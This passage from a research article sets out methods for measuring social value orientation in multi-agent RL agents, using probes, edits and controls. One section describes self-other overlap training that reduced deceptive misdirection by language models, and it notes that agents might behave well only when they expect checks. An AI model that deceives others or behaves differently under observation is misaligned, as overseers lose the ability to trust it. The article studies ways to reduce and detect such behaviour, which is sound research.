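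The output depends only on the second hidden layer, so identical activations there in both runs produce identical velocities. An agent with perfect overlap therefore couldn't lure the red agent, but it also couldn't slow down for it or turn back to fetch it. Making the competitor more indifferent is better for the red agent, and it moves the competitor's behaviour from a negative SVO angle towards 0°.

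Carauleanu and colleagues tried a version of the method on three language models, training them to process prompts about themselves and prompts about a burglar called Bob in a similar way. The rate at which the models misdirected Bob fell from 73.6% to 17.3% in the smallest model, and from 100% to 9.4% and 2.7% in the two larger ones. These prompts swap one subject for another, so they come closer to comparing self and other than the edited observations in the game do.

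### The case for the measure

Carauleanu and colleagues argue that deception depends on a distinction between self and other. A deceptive agent has to treat its own knowledge and goals differently from its victim's, so reducing the difference should make deception harder. *Self-Other Overlap*, the 2024 post that introduced the method, adds that it can be applied to many kinds of network and requires little understanding of their internal workings. Carauleanu and colleagues also hope that overlap will be hard to fake. An agent might behave well only because it expects someone to check its behaviour, but a measure based on its activations doesn't rely on what it chooses to show.

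Carauleanu has conceded that the networks in the game probably don't have very expressive representations of self or other, and that simply rewarding the agents for not deceiving would work just as well there. He expects the method to be more useful when the other agent is a real person, whose interests are hard to write into a reward, or when researchers can't trust what a model does under observation.

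He also agrees that even an altruist needs to distinguish itself from others. He proposes training for overlap together with a reward that roughly captures what people want, so that the agent keeps the distinctions it needs to earn the reward and loses the rest. This seems sensible for reducing deception, but whether the agent helps anyone would still depend on the reward. A high overlap score would show that the agent made few unnecessary distinctions between itself and others, but not that it had a prosocial orientation.

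Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Physical Deception result. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it depends on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other. The in-range and out-of-range runs illustrate this problem.

Kuhn and colleagues propose that an agent should use its own decision-making as a model of other agents. They trained one agent to collect food on a small grid and another to walk to one of the edges. A third system started from the food collector's weights and had to infer the second agent's goal only by watching it and a decoy that moved at random. Over five runs, the system learned to imitate the second agent far better than chance and performed nearly as well.

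This system has a form of overlap because it reuses machinery from one agent to understand another, but its objective doesn't include the other agent's success. Kuhn and colleagues describe the task as purely epistemic and plan to add the other agent's aims to the system's own policy later. A competitor could use the same method to predict a rival, so this kind of overlap is compatible with any social value orientation.

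Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, searched small networks trained on a cooperative game for units that respond both to an agent's own distress and to its partner's. Such units appeared under some conditions, including a suitable network size. Wyrick argues that a very large network can memorise each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse the same patterns. If so, a difference in self-other overlap between two agents might come from network size rather than orientation, so comparisons of orientation should keep size fixed.

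### Scores across assigned angles

A better test would be to train several networks at each of several SVO angles, say from −15° to 90°, using the projection form. There are at least three explanations for the overlap, and they predict different patterns.

If prosociality makes agents represent self and other more alike, overlap should rise steadily from −15° to 90°. If overlap reflects how much an agent can ignore its co-player, it should be highest at 0° and fall as the co-player's reward gets more weight, whether positive or negative. If it reflects how equally the agent values the two rewards, it should peak at 45° when there is one co-player.

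The table gives the quantities that matter for the last two accounts. In each column, a larger number predicts less overlap.

| Assigned orientation | Size of the weight on the co-player's reward, \|sin θ\| | Gap between the two weights, \|cos θ − sin θ\| |
|---|---|---|
| −15° | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three accounts predict more overlap at 0° than at −15°. Carauleanu and colleagues made roughly this comparison, so their result can't favour any one of the three. Comparing −15° with 15° would be more informative. The second account predicts similar overlap at both angles, because any need to track the co-player is about equal at each, while the other two predict more overlap at 15°. Comparing 45° with 90° would then separate those two, since overlap should keep rising if it depends on prosociality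 in general and fall if it depends on equal valuation.

Training could plausibly produce the peak at 45°. Suppose a new critic predicts a reward of 0.5 whenever any agent is about to eat an apple. At 0°, the agent's own apples are worth 1 and the co-player's are worth nothing, so training has to separate the two predictions. At 45°, both are worth 0.71, so training doesn't push the critic to distinguish them. A selfish agent might therefore start with a good deal of overlap and lose it, while an agent that weighs both rewards equally could keep it.

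The out-of-range and in-range pairs can test whether an agent ignores its co-player, but testing the account based on equal valuation would also require pairs in which the same good or bad outcome happens to one agent and then to the other. Physical Deception also gives a prosocial blue agent too little to do, because if the red agent always keeps up, the best way to help it is to walk straight to the goal, as a selfish agent would. If the red agent were slower, a prosocial blue agent would have to check where it was and wait for it, and the blue agent's in-range score should fall below that of a selfish agent.

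## How to test for an orientation in an agent's hidden states

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of whether agents trained at different SVO angles differ in their hidden states. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) came closest in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*. They trained twelve small agents in three groups, rewarded each agent when its group chose the same action, and found that hidden states were more closely related within groups than between them. But group-mates also received the same signal as input, which could produce this result even in untrained networks. Group-mates also shared most of their reward, so they hardly ever had to weigh their own outcome against someone else's.

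### Agents that differ only in their angle

For a direct test, an experimenter could train agents at −45°, −15°, 0°, 15°, 45°, 75° and 90°, using the projection form so that 0° means indifference. The game, network and length of training should be the same at every angle.

All the agents should also train with the same co-players, because if each agent trains only with others at its own angle, agents at different angles meet different kinds of partner. A researcher can train a varied set of co-players first, freeze them, and train every new agent against that set.

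Madhushani and colleagues use a network whose 128-unit memory layer feeds two separate hidden layers of 256 units each, one for the policy and one for the critic. This design is convenient because an experimenter can probe the policy's layer as well as the critic's. Both receive the whole memory layer, though, so the policy's layer can contain information that doesn't affect any action.

The experimenter should put the social term in the reward. A useful comparison would be a second set of agents with the term in the advantage instead, which, as Mohamed and colleagues note, leaves the critic's task unchanged. If 0° and 45° agents differ internally only when the term is in the reward, the difference probably comes from the critic's prediction task.

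### Three quantities to decode

- **Co-players' current reward.** This is the easiest to record and the least informative, because an agent can often see a co-player eat an apple.
- **Co-players' expected return.** This is the discounted reward they can still expect, which a projection-form critic needs to predict at any angle other than 0°. To calculate it, the experimenter saves the state of the game, restarts from there perhaps a hundred times, and averages what the co-players go on to earn.
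- **The agent's own expected return.** Agents at every angle except 90° have a direct reason to encode this. If a probe can't find it in a selfish agent, the method isn't working, and a failure to find the co-players' return there means little.

The expected returns from a saved state depend on which agents continue the game from it. Co-players can expect higher returns beside an altruist than beside a selfish agent. The experimenter should therefore restart the game with the agent she is testing, because its critic learned to predict returns under that agent's own play.

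### When own and others' returns rise together

In an orchard full of apples everybody can expect to do well, and in a bare one nobody can. Suppose the agent's own expected return $x$ and its co-players' average $y$ correlate at 0.9 across the recorded states. If we scale both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

$$y = 0.9x + e$$

where $e$ is the part of the co-players' return that the agent's own return doesn't predict. Own return explains $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in $y$, and $e$ makes up the other 19%. A probe on a selfish agent that encodes only its own return would therefore reach an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.81 for its co-players' return.

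Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what some simple information already predicts, which is 0.81 here. The ceiling is what one could predict from everything the agent has observed. If the ceiling is 0.95, a score of 0.88 recovers half of the available range, because

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.81}{0.95 - 0.81} = 0.5$$

With the same ceiling and uncorrelated returns, the floor would be 0 and a score of 0.88 would recover 93%.

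Garg shows that raw scores can mislead, using networks trained to combine noisy estimates from several studies. On a different kind of data, the probe's $R^2$ for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so the lower raw score doesn't show that the networks represented precision less well. Selfish and altruistic agents also encounter different situations as they play, so the same problem would affect a comparison of their raw scores.

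The experimenter can take own return out of the result in two ways. One is to train the probe to predict $e$ instead of $y$. The other, from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), is to train one probe on own return alone and a second on own return together with the hidden state. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the hidden state adds. The table shows the $R^2$ that linear probes would reach on four imaginary hidden states.

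| What the hidden state contains | Probe for $y$ | Probe for $e$ | Gain over own return alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| $e$ only | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| The sum $x + y$ only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Both returns separately | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |

She shouldn't simply subtract 0.81 from the ordinary score, because that would give the hidden state in the second row a score of −0.62, even though it contains everything that own return leaves out.

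The third row matters most for SVO. With one co-player, a 45° agent's critic has to output a number proportional to $x + y$. This number and the agent's own return together determine the co-player's return, so any 45° agent with a good critic passes the conditional test. The probe for $e$ is a harder test, because it works only if the hidden state separates the co-player's prospects from the agent's own. A clear gain at 0° would be more surprising than one at 45°, since a selfish agent's critic doesn't have to output anything about the co-player.

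### States where the returns diverge

The experimenter can also choose a game in which an agent's own return and its co-players' returns don't always rise together. In Externality Mushrooms, for example, red mushrooms reward only the eater, blue ones reward only the co-players, and green ones reward everybody.

This alone doesn't solve the problem. If an agent eats equal numbers of the three colours, its own reward from them has a correlation of almost −1 with its co-players' average reward. A selfish agent's own reward would then predict theirs almost perfectly, with the sign reversed.

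The co-players eat mushrooms too, which produces other combinations of returns. The experimenter can pick equal numbers of recorded states in which both returns are high, both are low, only the agent's is high, or only the co-players' is high. In this sample, the correlation between the two returns is close to zero, and so is the floor set by own return.

A researcher testing for co-players' current reward also has to allow for mushroom colour. If a network's hidden states encode that the agent has just eaten a blue mushroom, they contain enough information to work out what the co-players received, whether or not the network represents their benefit. The colour of the last mushroom eaten should therefore be part of the simple information used to set the baseline.

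### Raw inputs, untrained networks and shared recordings

A probe may also succeed because the answer is already visible in the agent's input. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, which tested whether driving networks predict where nearby vehicles will be one to four seconds later. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and reported only how much better the probe did on the network's internal activations. For an agent with a memory, the raw input should include its earlier observations as well as the current one.

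Untrained networks are another necessary comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing and several other methods can give plausible results on randomly initialised networks, much as standard analyses of brain scans once found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. A random recurrent layer still mixes and partly retains its inputs, so a probe may be able to read the co-players' positions and, from them, some information about how well the co-players are likely to do.

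The experimenter should feed all the agents the same recorded episodes, so that differences in what they see don't affect the comparison, and should start each episode from the first step so that their memories fill up normally. But she shouldn't treat similarity between two agents' hidden states on these recordings as a sign of anything social. Berg and colleagues trained agents separately to copy one of three fixed rules, and agents with the same rule agreed on 98.4% of their actions. Clear groups appeared in the hidden states when all the agents received the same inputs, although no agent had ever interacted with another. When each agent received its own random inputs instead, hidden states were no more related between agents with the same rule than between agents with different rules.

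A researcher may also want to know whether two agents represent the co-players' return in the same form, which she could test by training a probe on an agent with one angle and testing it on an agent with another. This won't work directly on separately trained networks, because unit 40 in one doesn't correspond to unit 40 in the other. She could continue training copies of a single network at different angles, which should keep their units roughly comparable. Or she could use some of the shared recordings to fit a linear map from one network's hidden state to the other's, and test the probe on the rest.

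One test for self-other overlap is to train a probe on an agent's hidden states to predict its own return, then check whether the same probe predicts its co-players' return. This works only on a set of states where the two returns are uncorrelated. If they correlate at 0.9, the probe will also predict the co-players' return in a network that represents nothing about the co-players.

### The hidden-automaton study

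*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) combines several of these checks in a single-agent setting. The agent tries to steer a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states and a rule for how each symbol changes its state. One of the simplest tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent and the environment are equally likely to be the one that picks the next symbol. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state, and it receives a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

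Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best possible play and compare the network with the true state at every step. He used three kinds of test:

- **On-policy probes** read the state from the network while the agent plays its own game.
- **Off-policy probes** read it while the network processes random play, so that the agent's habits don't determine which states come up.
- **Interventional probes** change the hidden state along the direction that encodes the automaton's state, and check whether the agent's action changes as the automaton's rule predicts. For comparison, Allchin made changes of the same size in random directions.

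He also trained the same type of network directly to output the state. It was almost perfectly accurate, so limited network capacity wasn't the reason when agents trained on reward failed to represent the state.

Allchin trained five agents on each of 153 new automata and counted a failure if the probe's accuracy was less than halfway between that of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy. By this standard, agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two states to the same next state, and on 20 of the 50 others. Most of these 106 failures came with poor reward, and only two reached 85% of the best possible reward.

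With off-policy probes, the number of failures rose from 106 to 112. On ten automata, the on-policy probes had looked better than they were because the agents' own play favoured some states over others. The same could happen in an SVO experiment if a considerate agent keeps its game in a few pleasant situations. The shared recordings guard against this, but each agent's own play is worth probing too, since its network may behave oddly in situations it has rarely met.

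The edits gave mixed results. On one task where the probe could read the state, editing the state produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for edits along random directions. Two of the five runs did no better than random. So agents trained the same way can all contain the same information but differ in whether they act on it.

Training quality also affected the probes. On a machine that counts in threes, a stronger learning algorithm raised the probe's advantage over guessing from 0.02 to 0.34. If 90° agents learn more slowly than 0° agents, they could represent less about everything, including their co-players. The experimenter should check that agents at each angle have learned about equally well, and should train one network directly to predict the co-players' return, as Allchin did for the automaton's state. That return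 depends partly on chance, so even this network won't reach an $R^2$ of 1, but its score gives an estimate of the highest score a probe could reach.

### What to edit in a social agent

The edit has to change how the co-players' represented return depends on the agent's own action. Under the projection form, raising that return equally for every action adds the same amount to each action's value, so it shouldn't change what the agent does.

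For example, the experimenter could place two mushrooms at equal distances from the agent. Both give the agent a reward of 1, but one also gives 1 to each co-player, and a mark shows which. The mark disappears before the agent chooses, so the agent has to remember it. To an agent with orientation angle $\theta$, the generous mushroom is worth $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ and the other $\cos\theta$. An agent with an angle between 0° and 90° should prefer the generous one, a competitive agent should avoid it, and a 0° agent should be indifferent. The co-players must not see the choice, or a selfish agent might be generous for strategic reasons.

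The experimenter then finds the direction in the hidden state that encodes which mushroom is generous and reverses it. A prosocial agent should now walk to the ungenerous mushroom, a competitive agent should walk to the generous one, and a selfish agent should choose as before.

An agent that has only learned to walk to marked mushrooms would also respond to this edit. To rule out this explanation, the experimenter can use two unrelated marks for the same gift, find the direction in trials with one mark, and edit it in trials with the other. If the direction encodes only the look of the first mark, the edit should not change the agent's behavior.

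The test should measure the agent's actual choice. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a driving network's mistaken predictions about another vehicle, the network's own plan became safer. But they read that plan from the network with another probe, so it is unclear whether the car would have driven differently.

### Counting agents, not time steps

Each trained agent should count as one observation, no matter how many steps are recorded from it. If a 45° agent scores higher than a 0° agent, the difference could come from their random starting weights, even with a thousand steps recorded from each. Agents that train together in a population aren't independent of each other, so the whole population should count as one observation.

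Allchin's results give a rough idea of how many agents are needed. On one of his harder tasks, the probe's advantage over guessing averaged 0.17 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With that much variation, an experimenter would need about 40 agents at each of two angles for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. Testing seven angles would take 280 agents, so the game would need to be small and fast. Fitting a curve to all seven angles, instead of comparing them in pairs, could reduce the number of agents needed.

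### Separating preference from conduct

Agents with different orientation angles usually also behave differently, so a difference in their hidden states may reflect their behavior rather than their values. Two further comparisons can distinguish these explanations.

One uses agents with the same orientation and opposite behaviour, such as the HarvestPatch altruists, most of whom held back while a few collected the apples. Those agents trained with the penalty form, however. Under the projection form, a 90° agent gains nothing from its own apples, so collectors might never appear. Wei and colleagues' two-player Cleanup is more suitable, because selfish pairs and 45° pairs both split into a cleaner and an eater. This gives four kinds of agent:

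| | Cleans the river | Eats the apples |
|---|---|---|
| **0°** | Selfish cleaner | Selfish eater |
| **45°** | Prosocial cleaner | Prosocial eater |

If the score for the co-player's return depends on orientation, the two prosocial agents should have similar scores, and those scores should differ from the selfish agents'. If it depends on conduct, the two cleaners should have similar scores whatever their angle. Comparing only a prosocial cleaner with a selfish eater can't show which explanation is right, because those agents differ in both orientation and conduct.

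The reverse comparison uses agents with different orientations and the same behaviour. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, a 0° agent and a 45° agent should both always cooperate, so they have the same experiences. But each player then gets 3 points every round, so there is no variation in payoff for a probe to predict. The experimenter could add variation by using a light at the start of half the games to signal that the partner will receive 10 extra points later, whatever either player does.

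The bonus doesn't affect either agent's own return or give either a reason to act differently. But until the partner receives it, a 45° critic should predict about 7 points more than usual (before discounting), while a 0° critic should predict no more than usual. Only the 45° agent therefore has to remember the light after it goes out. If a probe can read the bonus much better from the 45° agent's memory than from the 0° agent's, the preference has changed the network in a case where it can't have changed the behaviour. The difference would be due to the critic, since the policy doesn't need information about the bonus.

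### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows the results expected on these tests under each of the four hypotheses about internal differences. The probe for $e$ uses the part of the co-players' return that the agent's own return doesn't predict, and the self-to-other test uses balanced states with one co-player.

| Hypothesis | Probe for $e$ | Own-return probe tested on the co-player's return | Reversing which mushroom is generous | Cleaners and eaters |
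|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only prosocial agents represent others' outcomes | Works at 45° to 90°, fails at 0° and below | No clear prediction | Changes the choices of prosocial agents only | Scores differ by angle |
| All agents represent others' outcomes but weigh them differently | Works about equally well at every angle | No clear prediction | Has opposite effects above and below 0°, and none at 0° | Scores are similar in all four |
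| Prosocial agents represent self and other alike | Works poorly at 45°, where the network mainly holds the sum | Works best at 45° | Has the same effect at 45° as changing which mushroom pays the agent itself | Overlap differs by angle |
| There are only local habits | Does no better than on raw inputs at any angle | Fails | Has no more effect than a random edit when the mark changes | Any differences follow the role |

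The agents at −45° provide a check on the first row, because their critics' task depends on the co-players' return as much as it does at 45°. If the probe for $e$ works equally well at both angles and fails at 0°, the networks represent others' outcomes whenever the training reward depends on them, whether it rises or falls with those outcomes. Only the mushroom choice would then show which agents are prosocial.
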